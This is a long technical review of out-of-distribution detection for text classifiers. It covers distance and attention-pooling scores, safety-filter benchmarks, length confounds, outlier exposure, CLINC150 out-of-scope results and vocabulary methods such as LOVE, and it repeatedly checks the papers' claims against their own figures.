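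Talur and colleagues trained on subsets of the intents in CLINC150, the set of requests that Larson and colleagues collected. Out-of-scope requests became harder to detect as the number of intents grew. With all 150 intents, the average distance from an out-of-scope request to the known intents was 37% shorter than with three, because more intents leave less empty space for unknown requests.

### Averages that hide unusual words

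Many detectors represent a text by the average of its token vectors, so a text with unusual tokens can still have a normal average. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages are close to (0, 0), so neither Mahalanobis nor k-NN distance between averages can separate the unfamiliar texts from the familiar ones.

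AP-OOD replaces the plain average with *attention pooling*, a weighted average whose weights depend on a learned vector w. A token with vector z gets a weight proportional to exp(β z·w), where β controls how uneven the weights are. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar tokens have z·w of 2 and −2, so their weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the weighted average of z·w is 1.93. Both unfamiliar tokens have z·w of 0, so their average is 0, which now clearly separates the two texts.

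The full score uses many such vectors, w₁ to w_M. For each one, it computes the weighted average for the new text and subtracts the same quantity for the whole training set, then squares the differences and adds them up. AP-OOD learns its weights from familiar text alone, and a final term in the score stops training from shrinking the vectors to zero. With β = 0, all tokens get equal weight. If M also equals the number of entries in a token vector, the distance becomes the Mahalanobis distance, so AP-OOD generalises the older score.

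Hofmann and colleagues tested it mainly on two models that generate text. One was PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC news. They gave it articles from other outlets, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. The other model translated English into French. The table gives FPR95.

| Unfamiliar input | Mahalanobis on averages | Best earlier method | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, mean of four datasets | 39.7% | 27.8% | 4.7% |
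| Summarisation, CNN and Daily Mail articles | 92.2% | 74.2% | 12.9% |
| Translation, mean of eight datasets | 84.3% | 77.1% | 70.4% |

The CNN and Daily Mail result is striking because those articles are also news, and the older scores missed most of them. AP-OOD was still the best method in translation, but it accepted 70% of unfamiliar sentences, which is too many for it to be much use. Perplexity was the best earlier method in translation. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that it does relatively well there because a sentence has few correct translations, whereas an article has many acceptable summaries, which makes a summariser's uncertainty hard to interpret.

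The paper's one test on a classifier used recordings of machines, and AP-OOD had an FPR95 of 22.4%, compared with 36.4% for confidence. The evidence for text classifiers is indirect. The problem with averages applies to them too, since a deletion request in the last line of a long delivery email would barely move the average. But in the summarisation and translation tests, AP-OOD learned from 100,000 familiar texts, far more than the shop has.

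### Typical prompts as a safety filter

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues turned distance into a filter for chatbots. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, treat safe prompts as ID text and flag whatever differs from them, so the filter needs no harmful examples. Their system, T3, works as follows:

1. Three separate embedding models turn each prompt into a vector of length 1.
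2. Around every safe reference prompt, T3 draws a ball that reaches the prompt's k-th nearest safe neighbour. It records whether a new prompt falls inside any ball, and how many balls contain it.
3. Around the new prompt, it draws a ball that reaches the k-th nearest of the *other new prompts*. It records whether any safe prompts lie inside, and what share of them do.
4. The three models yield twelve numbers per prompt. A statistical model fitted to safe prompts measures how unusual that combination is.

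FAR95, which the paper calls "FPR@95", is the share of safe prompts that a filter flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. The T3 column shows results for the version that uses a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the safe data.

| Harmful text | T3 | Perspective API | DuoGuard | k-NN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 2.0% | 51.7% | 75.2% | 90.0% |
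| Davidson (hateful and offensive tweets) | 3.5% | 10.7% | 61.7% | 94.3% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 67.4% | 87.9% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions to chatbots) | 87.6% | 84.3% | 80.6% | 99.7% |

Ganguly and colleagues claim that T3 reduces false alarms on OffensEval 37-fold compared with DuoGuard, an open safety classifier, which they call the best baseline. But Perspective API did better than DuoGuard in the same table. Compared with Perspective API, T3 reduces false alarms about 26-fold on OffensEval and threefold on Davidson, but has more false alarms on Civil Comments.

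Much of T3's success on tweets may also have nothing to do with harm. The safe prompts were instructions written for chatbots, and the harmful texts came from social media, so a detector that recognised tweets would have scored well. Results were generally much weaker on harmful questions to chatbots, whose format is closer to the safe prompts. The other version of T3 flagged 78.5% of safe prompts on BeaverTails. OR-Bench is a fairer test because it supplies both the safe and the toxic prompts. After training on 3,500 of the safe ones, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.93 and a FAR95 of 25%, while Meta's Llama Guard had a FAR95 of 15%. T3's result is respectable for a filter trained without toxic prompts, but its FAR95 is still far above 2%.

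Step 3's measurements depend on which other prompts arrive at the same time, and in the tests the new prompts included a whole benchmark of harmful ones. A live service receives a few harmful prompts scattered among thousands of ordinary ones, and Ganguly and colleagues' tables don't show how well step 3 works under those conditions. This matters in practice because removing step 3 raised T3's FAR95 from under 2% to between 21% and 35% on four benchmarks.

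T3 failed when safe and harmful texts were nearly the same. On pairs of chatbot replies, one preferred by people and the other rejected, every method performed at about chance level. Ganguly and colleagues point out that the preferred replies contained lists of profanities, so the text treated as typical included content the filter was supposed to catch.

In one comparison, plain distance scores tended to rank harmful requests as more ordinary than safe ones. Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance (an AUROC below 0.5) on five of six sets of attacks and harmful requests, with a low of 0.22.

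### Matching the lengths of texts

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, investigated how distance scores can go wrong in this way, starting with text length. Saghir compared ordinary text messages with spam, ordinary tweets with hate speech, non-toxic with toxic chatbot requests, and harmless prompts with *jailbreaks*, which try to get around a chatbot's safety rules. Each comparison used 200 to 250 normal texts as the reference and took its vectors from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model.

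Saghir sorted the texts into bins by number of tokens and drew the same number of normal and anomalous texts from each bin. A bin with 30 normal messages and five spam messages would contribute five of each, and a bin with only one kind would contribute nothing. The table shows AUROC before and after this matching.

| Score | Spam | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H, from the spread of token vectors and their movement between layers | 0.919 → 0.530 | 0.836 → 0.455 |
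| CED-1C, from Mahalanobis distances to several reference texts | 0.890 → 0.828 | 0.839 → 0.626 |
| Trajectory radius, from a Mahalanobis distance on nine summary features | 0.828 → 0.848 | 0.765 → 0.850 |

Before the messages were matched for length, the average spam message was more than twice as long as the average ordinary one, and Input-D²H had detected little besides that difference. The other two scores kept most or all of their performance on spam after matching, so length doesn't explain every good result. Input-D²H had the highest figure before matching, so the unmatched figures couldn't have shown which score's performance would drop sharply.

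In the analysis of trajectory radius, matching by length left only 30% of the texts in the spam data, so the matched results describe only lengths at which both kinds of message occur. Length is also sometimes a legitimate clue. If spam really is longer, a spam filter may as well use length, though it will miss short spam.

### Good features with a backward ranking

Trajectory radius has a different weakness, which is that it can miss information its own features contain. Its nine features describe how a text's internal vectors change from layer to layer, for example how much they turn between neighbouring layers. On new, length-matched hate-speech data, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples used these features to reach an AUROC of 0.644. Distance from normal tweets, computed from the same features, got 0.444, meaning that it ranked hateful tweets as slightly less unusual than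 normal ones.

For example, suppose normal texts lie at −4, −3, 3 and 4 on a line, and anomalous ones at 0, 1 and 2. The detector's reference point is the mean of the normal texts, which is 0. The anomalous texts have a mean of 1, but each of them is closer to 0 than any normal text is, so the AUROC is 0. Someone who knew the labels could separate the groups perfectly by checking whether a text lies between 0 and 2.

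Saghir splits the average squared distance of a group G from the reference into two parts:

mean distance = (ν − μ)ᵀ P (ν − μ) + tr(P C)

Here μ is the mean of the reference texts, and P is the inverse of their covariance matrix, with a small constant added to keep the inverse stable. The group has mean ν and covariance matrix C. The first term is the distance of the group's centre from the reference mean, and the second is the spread of the group around its own centre. With P taken as 1, the example gives 0 + 12.5 = 12.5 for the normal texts and 1 + 0.67 = 1.67 for the anomalous ones.

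The next table applies this to the new data, with each part given as anomalous minus normal.

| Anomalous texts | Difference in centre | Difference in spread | Total | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | +0.4 | −2.1 | −1.7 | 0.444 |
| Toxic requests | +0.7 | −2.4 | −1.7 | 0.457 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.1 | −1.1 | +3.0 | 0.657 |
| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | +9.4 | 0.742 |

In all four cases the anomalous group's centre was farther away. Hateful tweets and toxic requests also varied less than normal texts, and this outweighed the small shift of the centre. Ordinary tweets vary more perhaps because they can be about anything, but Saghir didn't establish the cause.

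To test the role of spread, Saghir moved the anomalous points towards or away from their centre until they were as spread out as the normal points. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hate speech and from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic requests, but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 for spam, so spread affects the ranking. This procedure can't repair a real detector because it requires knowing which texts are anomalous.

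Reversing the score isn't a general fix either. It would raise the hate-speech result to 0.556 but lower the spam result to 0.258, and a developer without labelled anomalies can't tell which direction is right.

### Where the reversal did and did not recur

Saghir fixed the method in advance and then looked for the same pattern in new data. It recurred for toxic comments in Civil Comments (AUROC 0.467) and for ironic tweets compared with non-ironic ones (0.435). A k-NN score on the same features did no better on irony (0.415). The pattern also held for most of the other language models tested, which had 360 million to 4 billion parameters. The evidence is weaker for toxic requests, because the new data left only 62 matched texts of each kind and the margin of error included 0.5.

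The reversal didn't recur in ten further comparisons. Distance worked better than chance in five of them: prompt injections (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model), another set of jailbreaks, news topics, product reviews and encyclopedia categories. In the other five, including offensive tweets and IMDB reviews, the results were too close to chance to show whether distance helped. So the reversal is a risk mainly for anomalies that form a narrow group within varied everyday text.

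Trajectory features are unusual, and most developers would use the ordinary final-layer vectors. Saghir tested these too, with a k-NN score. They gave a good AUROC of 0.891 on spam but only 0.302 on toxic requests, an even stronger reversal than with the trajectory features. On new topics and intents they always did better than chance, though by very different amounts:

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | AUROC, final-layer k-NN |
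|---|---|---|
| ROSTD requests | Requests outside the known intents | 0.921 |
| World news | Sports news | 0.904 |
| Five SNIPS intents | Two other intents | 0.806 |
| CLINC150 requests | Out-of-scope requests | 0.668 |
| Five news categories | All other categories | 0.638 |
| 50 kinds of question to a bank | 27 other kinds | 0.573 |

The detector did little better than guessing on the bank questions, which are the most similar to the shop's inbox. Saghir took the vectors from a model that hadn't been fine-tuned on the familiar intents. On CLINC150, Talur and colleagues reached 0.948 after fine-tuning RoBERTa on five examples per intent. They used a different model and didn't match lengths, but the gap is consistent with Uppaal and colleagues' results on news categories, where a model without fine-tuning also did poorly at detecting new classes from a familiar source.

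## How far detection holds across tasks and domains

Benchmarks that test many detectors on many datasets give a shop a better idea of how well its detector will work. Saghir's best results alone would lead the shop to expect far too much.

### Eight detectors on one classifier

In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on seven categories of news headlines and tested eight detectors that need no examples of unfamiliar text. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so the figures are dated, but the differences between kinds of text are still instructive. The first three columns of figures give AUROC.

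| Unfamiliar text | Confidence | Energy | k-NN distance | FPR95, k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from ten other categories | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.801 | 73.9% |
| Tweets on similar topics | 0.748 | 0.848 | 0.929 | 34.4% |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.842 | 0.926 | 0.964 | 22.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.953 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 2.2% |
| Text in other languages | 0.951 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 1.4% |
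| Random words from the familiar headlines | 0.590 | 0.601 | 0.676 | 85.7% |

k-NN distance had the highest AUROC of the eight detectors in every row. Even so, it accepted 74% of the headlines from other categories, which are the closest equivalent here to "Please delete my account".

For the last row, Baran and colleagues pooled the words of all headlines in a category and recombined them at random. The results are obvious nonsense to a person, but the detectors mostly accepted them. They conclude that models like RoBERTa still tend to behave like a bag-of-words model. This can matter for sensible messages too, because "Refund received but no parcel" and "Parcel received but no refund" contain the same words but belong to different teams.

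Baran and colleagues also report that background shift is particularly hard to detect. To test it, they trained classifiers on one of three review datasets and used the other two as unfamiliar text. To test semantic shift, they did the same with newsgroup posts about computers, politics and sport. When they used the classifier's confidence to detect unfamiliar text, the average AUROC was 0.93 for the newsgroup posts and 0.82 for the reviews.

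But computers and sport are very different subjects. When the new classes were headlines from the same news site, k-NN distance reached only 0.80, below its worst result on the reviews (0.85). So whether new classes or new styles are harder to detect depends on which classes and styles the researchers pick.

Even the direction of a comparison matters:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar text | FPR95, k-NN |
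|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | SST-2 sentences | 3.8% |
| SST-2 sentences | Yelp reviews | 81.0% |
| IMDB reviews | SST-2 sentences | 12.5% |
| SST-2 sentences | IMDB reviews | 88.3% |

Baran and colleagues point out that SST-2 sentences average about 10 words, against 133 for Yelp and 231 for IMDB. They didn't test length as an explanation, and length alone wouldn't explain why a model trained on short sentences fails to flag a long review as out-of-distribution.

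### No best method

*NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 methods for *anomaly detection* on eight datasets. In this task, a method learns from normal text alone, without a classifier, and then must pick out texts from a class missing from its training data. Sixteen of the methods apply a general-purpose detector to embeddings from BERT or OpenAI. The table gives the AUROC on four of the datasets for the three methods that came first on at least one dataset.

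| Dataset | OpenAI + LUNAR | DATE | OpenAI + ECOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC News (entertainment as the anomaly) | 0.973 | 0.903 | 0.722 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.945 | 0.609 | 0.598 |
| Text-message spam | 0.719 | 0.940 | 0.432 |
| Film reviews | 0.647 | 0.519 | 0.737 |

LUNAR, a neural network that builds on older methods for finding local outliers, performed best on five of the eight datasets when it used OpenAI's embeddings. DATE, which trains a transformer to detect replaced words, performed best on both spam datasets. Spam messages are full of phone numbers, prices and odd formatting, which a method that checks individual words can detect. An entertainment story is harder for such a method because it uses ordinary words and differs from other stories only in its subject.

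The paper says that methods using embeddings consistently beat those that read the text directly, but DATE's results on spam contradict this. On film reviews, all eight methods that used BERT's embeddings did worse than chance.

The paper recommends research into choosing a detection method automatically. The shop would have trouble choosing one by hand, because a fair comparison needs examples of the requests it failed to foresee.

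### Why unrelated text makes detection look easy

Suppose the shop tests a detector on 900 cooking recipes and 100 requests to delete an account. The detector's AUROC is 0.99 on the recipes and 0.60 on the deletion requests. AUROC on a mixture is the average over its parts, weighted by their size, so the overall result is 0.951, which looks excellent even though the detector is barely better than guessing on the deletion requests, the kind of message customers send.

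Pairing two unrelated tasks makes a detection test easy. Film reviews and maths problems differ in length, vocabulary and punctuation, and a detector that picks up any one of these differences will score well. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long et al., 2024) reports the same pattern with images, where most detectors improved significantly as the semantic shift grew.

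Larson and colleagues had already criticised such tests in 2019. They wrote that earlier researchers took their unfamiliar text from a few coherent classes that differed substantially from the familiar ones. A real user who only partly knows what an assistant can do will ask for things close to that.

### Do the scores answer the right question?

Harder test data would give more accurate results, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al., ICML 2025) argues that the scores themselves are the problem. Confidence and other logit scores measure how uncertain a classifier is about which known label to assign. Distance scores measure whether a text's features are atypical. Neither kind of score measures whether the text came from a different distribution.

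Checking for low confidence therefore misses "Please delete my account", and it also flags some ordinary emails. For example, "You billed me twice for the parcel I returned" could go to either of two teams, so the classifier's confidence is low.

Distance-based detection fails when a new class shares its features with a known one. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537.

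Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. In tests on larger image models, Li and colleagues kept only the directions in the feature space that best separated the familiar images from one particular set of unfamiliar ones. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar images the model will receive.

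They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate how much error would remain with any distance score. Even with the largest model's features, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a hard set of images. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong because a non-linear method might separate images that a linear one can't. Still, the features of familiar and unfamiliar images clearly overlapped a good deal.

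They make a similar objection to likelihood. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood. Yet if both kinds of input are equally common, 2 is about 7 times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, while −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar. What separates them is the ratio

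p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

and the top half of that ratio requires some idea of what OOD inputs look like. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend likelihood ratios as a principled method. The two papers are closer than their titles suggest. A ratio works if its stand-in for unfamiliar text is a good one, as with the ratio of an original to a fine-tuned language model, which did well on new datasets and much less well on new intents.

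### One test on text

Most of Li and colleagues' experiments use images. Their main test on text applied the four logit scores to BART, a transformer fine-tuned on the inference dataset Multi-NLI. The two unfamiliar datasets were SNLI, whose sentence pairs come from image captions, and QNLI, adapted from questions and answers about Wikipedia.

The paper's text reports an FPR95 above 0.95 on SNLI and above 0.92 on QNLI. Its results table gives 0.950 to 0.957 for SNLI but only 0.826 to 0.884 for QNLI. By either set of figures, the scores were no better than guessing on SNLI and not much better on QNLI.

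It is less clear how much harm these misses would do. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so BART may have labelled many of the SNLI pairs correctly, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy on them. The test also didn't include a distance score, so the paper provides no direct evidence on text for the argument about distance, although Saghir's result on bank questions fits that argument well.

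### When the wrong question gives a useful answer

A score that measures how atypical a text's features are, rather than whether the text is out of distribution, can still be useful if the two usually go together. Text from a foreign domain tends to have atypical features, which is why k-NN distance caught nearly all the Yelp reviews sent to a headline classifier, and why Uppaal and colleagues got almost perfect results with entirely new datasets. Li and colleagues' argument means that detection can't be guaranteed, and on Baran and colleagues' SST-2 classifier, k-NN distance missed 81% of Yelp reviews. Such detectors still have some value for a team that mainly wants to catch recipes and spam.

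If the shop cares more about wrong labels than about foreign text, measuring uncertainty about the label is close to what it needs. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that confidence was poor at separating familiar from unfamiliar recordings of brain activity but still predicted the model's accuracy, except when confidence was very high. The paper proposes running an OOD detector alongside a measure of uncertainty and letting either one trigger a review. Brain recordings aren't text, but Arora and colleagues' results on background shift suggest the same. The exception at very high confidence is serious, though, because it covers silent errors.

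Detection is more likely to work when developers know roughly what kind of unfamiliar text to expect, because they can then include examples of it in training.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train a classifier to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated texts. For K labels, training minimises

average of −ln p(correct label) over familiar texts + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ ln pₖ over outliers

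The second term is smallest when the classifier gives every label the same probability. With the shop's three labels, the minimum is ln 3, or 1.10. "Please delete my account", classified with a confidence of 0.93, would contribute 2.30, so training on it as an outlier would push its three probabilities towards one third each. The developers could then flag low-confidence messages as before.

The text experiments used small recurrent networks as classifiers, sentences from Wikipedia as outliers, and λ = 1. The researchers tested on datasets the networks had never seen. The false alarm rate here is the share of familiar texts flagged when the detector catches 90% of unfamiliar ones.

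| Familiar text | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | False alarms, before | False alarms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.827 | 0.977 | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC (short questions) | 0.821 | 0.993 | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST (film reviews) | 0.616 | 0.893 | 74.9% | 27.3% |

Training with Project Gutenberg books as the outliers instead gave 0.901 on the film reviews. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this and similar results with images that the outliers used in training needn't resemble the ones the classifier meets later.

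Li and colleagues disagree, having found that outlier exposure improved an image classifier's detection of most sets of new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from ordinary photographs. Accuracy also fell by more than 10% on pictures of familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. Similarly, a router trained to be unsure about web text might lose confidence in the message "yo where's my stuff", which it should send to delivery.

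Part of the disagreement comes from how varied the outliers are. Hendrycks and colleagues also got weak results from narrow collections. In one image test, increasing the number of outlier classes from 10 to 30 raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 78.5% to 85.1%, and further classes added almost nothing. They also found that the outliers should resemble the familiar data, because otherwise the network can learn to identify them by a trivial cue. They tested their film-review classifier on other datasets, which is the easier kind of test.

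### An added label for "none of these"

Developers can also give the classifier an extra label and train it on examples of unknown input. Li and colleagues tried this with pictures, using keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as the unknown examples. The classifier gave the extra label to bottles and cans but not to hamsters and mice, which were also unknown but look more like porcupines than cups. The test was harsh, because two classes are a very narrow sample of all unknown input. Hendrycks and colleagues had also found an extra class less effective than using low confidence as the signal of unknown input, even with outlier exposure.

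The standard test for text is Larson and colleagues' CLINC150, whose 1,200 out-of-scope requests took a lot of work to collect. Crowd workers wrote some of them by mistake, when a request meant for one of the 150 intents matched none. They wrote the rest from prompts on topics outside the assistant's scope. Only about 69% of the requests from these prompts were actually out of scope, so people who knew all 150 intents had to check them.

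The table shows how BERT did in 2019. Recall is the share of 1,000 out-of-scope requests that it caught.

| Method | Accuracy on the 150 intents | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extra label, 100 out-of-scope examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra label, 250 out-of-scope examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Confidence threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate in-or-out classifier, 250 examples plus 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

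Another 150 well-chosen examples raised recall by 19 points. Thousands of Wikipedia sentences were much less use. Without them, and with far fewer in-scope requests to balance the training data, the separate classifier had caught 46.5%. A classifier can learn to recognise encyclopedia prose without learning anything about "create a contact labeled mom". (Three weaker classifiers did gain from the extra sentences.)

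Hendrycks and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences with great success, but their method was different and their unfamiliar text came from other datasets. The contrast suggests that general outliers help a classifier reject general outliers. To reject near misses, it needs examples of near misses, as Li and colleagues largely argue.

### Hidden intents

Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, hid some of CLINC150's intents during training and treated them as unknown. They did the same with questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. Their method finds two clusters of training requests per intent, draws a boundary around each cluster, and rejects any request that falls outside every boundary. They used some requests with unknown intents to set the boundaries' width.

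The reported F1 scores are for the unknown requests and depend on how many of them the test contains. The third column gives the F1 of a detector that rejects everything, assuming that every intent is equally common in the test.

| Dataset | Intents known | Reject everything | Confidence | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 25% | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| CLINC150 | 75% | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
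| Stack Overflow | 25% | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Stack Overflow | 75% | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Xu and colleagues write that every method's F1 falls as more intents become known, and they take this as a sign that crowded intents are harder to tell from unknown ones. But in their own results, F1 rises for the confidence method. Where F1 does fall, some of the drop is expected just because fewer requests are unknown.

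Their method still beats the other detectors on this measure in every setting, but the trade-off is worse performance on ordinary requests. With 75% of CLINC150's intents known, its average F1 on the known intents was 0.66, compared with 0.84 for the confidence method.

### CLINC150 and a prompted language model

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, reused the original out-of-scope requests from CLINC150. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with an extra out-of-scope label and 250 out-of-scope examples, and it detected 58.1% of the 1,000 test requests, almost exactly the share BERT detected in 2019 with the same number of examples. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, detected 85.6% using a prompt that listed the intents and allowed "out of scope" as an answer. CLINC150 has been public for years, so Claude may have been trained on some of the requests.

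On the 150 intents, RoBERTa reached 96.0% accuracy and Claude 89.2%, so Claude made nearly three times as many errors, although the paper calls their accuracy "comparable". Readers can work out roughly what kinds of error these were from the published percentages and F1 scores.

| Error | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope request given one of the 150 intents (of 1,000) | 419 | 144 |
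| In-scope request given the wrong intent (of 4,500) | about 170 | about 330 |
| In-scope request called out of scope (of 4,500) | about 10 | about 160 |

Errors of the last kind are the least harmful, since the user learns that the assistant hasn't understood. The other two kinds can be silent. Claude made about 470 of these potentially silent errors, compared with 590 for RoBERTa.

That advantage depends on the test's mix of requests, 18% of which are out of scope. If 100 of the shop's 2,000 daily messages were out of scope and the error rates stayed the same, RoBERTa would mislabel about 113 messages a day and Claude about 153. Claude would make fewer silent errors only if more than about one message in nine were out of scope. A shop that worries mostly about unforeseen requests might still prefer Claude, because it would send only 14 of the 100 out-of-scope messages to the wrong team,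 compared with 42 for RoBERTa.

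## Making classifiers more accurate on unfamiliar text

A detector can stop "yo where's my stuff" before the router mislabels it, but then a person has to read the message and send it to delivery. It would be better if the router labeled it correctly. Developers can try changing how a classifier represents words, how it splits text or what data it learns from, or replacing it with a prompted language model.

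| Remedy | Helps with unseen words? | Helps with background shift? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors built from spelling | Yes, if the spelling hints at the meaning | Hardly | A huge table or a second small model |
| Spelling correction | Typos only | Hardly | Erases some new words and dialect |
| Random subword splits | Mainly typos | Hardly | Longer inputs during training |
| Vocabulary expansion | Yes, for the words added | Partly, if the new source has its own terms | Someone has to choose the words |
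| Reading bytes or images | Mainly typos and rare scripts | Hardly | Longer inputs (bytes) or weaker knowledge (images) |
| Training on noise | Yes, for the kinds of noise added | Only if the new source is noisy | Can lower accuracy on clean text |
| Continued pre-training | Yes, if the words occur in the new text | Yes | Computation and a sample of new text |
| Retraining on new labels | Yes | Yes | Labelling, and some forgetting |
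| Prompted language model | Mostly | Often | Price, and local rules it doesn't know |

### Building a vector from spelling

An embedding table with one row per word has no vector for an unseen word such as "natuee". FastText, a method from 2017, also stores vectors for short sequences of characters, and it represents an unseen word by adding up the vectors of the word's sequences. *Deep Learning Models for Representing Out-of-Vocabulary Words* (Lochter, Silva and Almeida, 2020) gives the example of "model", whose three-character sequences are "<mo", "mod", "ode", "del" and "el>". The angle brackets mark the start and end of the word.

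"Nature" and "natuee" each have six such sequences and share three ("<na", "nat" and "atu"). The typo's vector should therefore keep some of the meaning of "nature", which an unknown token would lose completely.

The same method can give a new word a misleading vector. "Bricked" shares five of its seven sequences with "tricked", but the meanings of "tricked" and "brick" have little to do with a dead phone. Lochter and colleagues call this the main drawback of methods that use only spelling, which give a word the same vector in every sentence. In their comparison, the best method varied by task, but models that used both spelling and the surrounding words generally did well.

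FastText also needs a lot of memory. The version tested by Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek (2022), in *Imputing Out-of-Vocabulary Embeddings with LOVE Makes Language Models Robust with Little Cost*, had 969 million parameters. Their own method, LOVE, has about 6.5 million. It is a small network that learns to imitate the vectors of an existing model, in four steps:

1. Take a known word, such as "misspelling", and look up its vector in FastText or BERT.
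2. Damage the word by dropping, swapping, inserting or replacing a letter, which might give "mispelling". (Sometimes LOVE uses a synonym instead.)
3. Compute a new vector from the letters and word pieces of the damaged word.
4. Adjust the network so that this vector moves towards the original word's vector and away from those of other words, including lookalikes such as "dispelling".

The loss for one word is

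−ln [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ))]

where s⁺ is the similarity to the right vector, each s⁻ is the similarity to a wrong one, and τ is 0.07. Suppose s⁺ is 0.8. An unrelated word with a similarity of 0.1 adds less than 0.0001 to the loss, so the network learns almost nothing from it. "Dispelling", at 0.6, adds about 0.056. Leaving out the lookalikes lowered LOVE's accuracy on film-review sentences (SST-2) from 81.4% to 78.6%.

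LOVE can be added to an existing model. When BERT's tokenizer splits a word into pieces, LOVE replaces the pieces with one vector. The table gives accuracy on SST-2 with simulated scanning errors.

| Model | No typos | 10% typos | 30% typos | 50% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 82.3% | 68.2% | 59.8% | 56.7% |
| FastText with LOVE | 82.1% | 79.8% | 74.9% | 74.2% |
| BERT | 91.5% | 88.2% | 78.9% | 74.7% |
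| BERT with LOVE | 91.5% | 88.3% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

At a typo rate of 30%, LOVE added 15 points to FastText's score and about 5 to BERT's, with almost no loss on clean sentences. LOVE was trained on keyboard slips and other letter edits, while the test used scanning errors, so the gains didn't come simply from training on the same kind of error. On a different task, finding names in news text, adding LOVE lowered BERT's score on clean text from 91.2 to 89.9.

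### Correcting the spelling first

A developer could instead correct the spelling of the input without changing the classifier. Chen and colleagues tried a crude corrector that replaced each corrupted word with the most similar of 20,000 known words. On SST-2 with typos, FastText scored 67.4% with the corrector and 60.5% without it, while LOVE scored 73.2%. On the other three datasets, FastText with the corrector scored higher than LOVE, but the corrector took about 400 times as long as LOVE.

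That test applied the corrector only to corrupted words, so it did not measure the harm a corrector can do by changing correct ones. Chen and colleagues give the example of a corrector that breaks a mathematical statement by changing "aleph" to "alpha". They also report that putting a corrector in front of BERT consistently lowered its score on film-review sentences by 0.5 to 2 points.

The shop's corrector might turn "Zyntra" into "mantra" and "bricked" into "bricks". The router would then receive only known words, so neither original word would appear in a log of unseen words. A list of product names for the corrector to leave alone would protect "Zyntra" but not "bricked".

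Sperduti and Moreo add that there is often no single correct form to restore. "Labor" and "labour" are both standard, and a classifier should handle either. Converting slang or dialect into standard language can also remove information that a task needs.

### Changing how the tokenizer splits words

Tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos, according to *TokSuite* (2025), because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. *Subword regularization* prepares a model for this by randomly varying how words are split during training. With byte-pair encoding, for example, the tokenizer can skip some merges each time it reads a sentence. "Parcel" might then be a single token in one pass through the data and split into "par" and "cel" in the next, while the sentence keeps the same label.

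If a customer later types "parcle" and the tokenizer splits it into "par" and "cle", the router's training will at least have included "par" in delivery emails. The variation makes inputs longer during training, but developers can turn it off afterwards, so the finished classifier is no slower. It doesn't help with "Zyntra", because the word's pieces give no clue to what it is.

*Vocabulary expansion* gives chosen words their own entries in the model's vocabulary. Developers assign each word a starting vector, which can simply be the average of the vectors of its old pieces, and then train the model on text that contains the word. Mehta and colleagues had found that models partly reassemble split words in their inner layers, so they converted the reassembled vector into an embedding and used that as the starting vector. For several languages in non-Latin scripts, this method beat simpler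 ways of choosing a starting vector by about 20 points.

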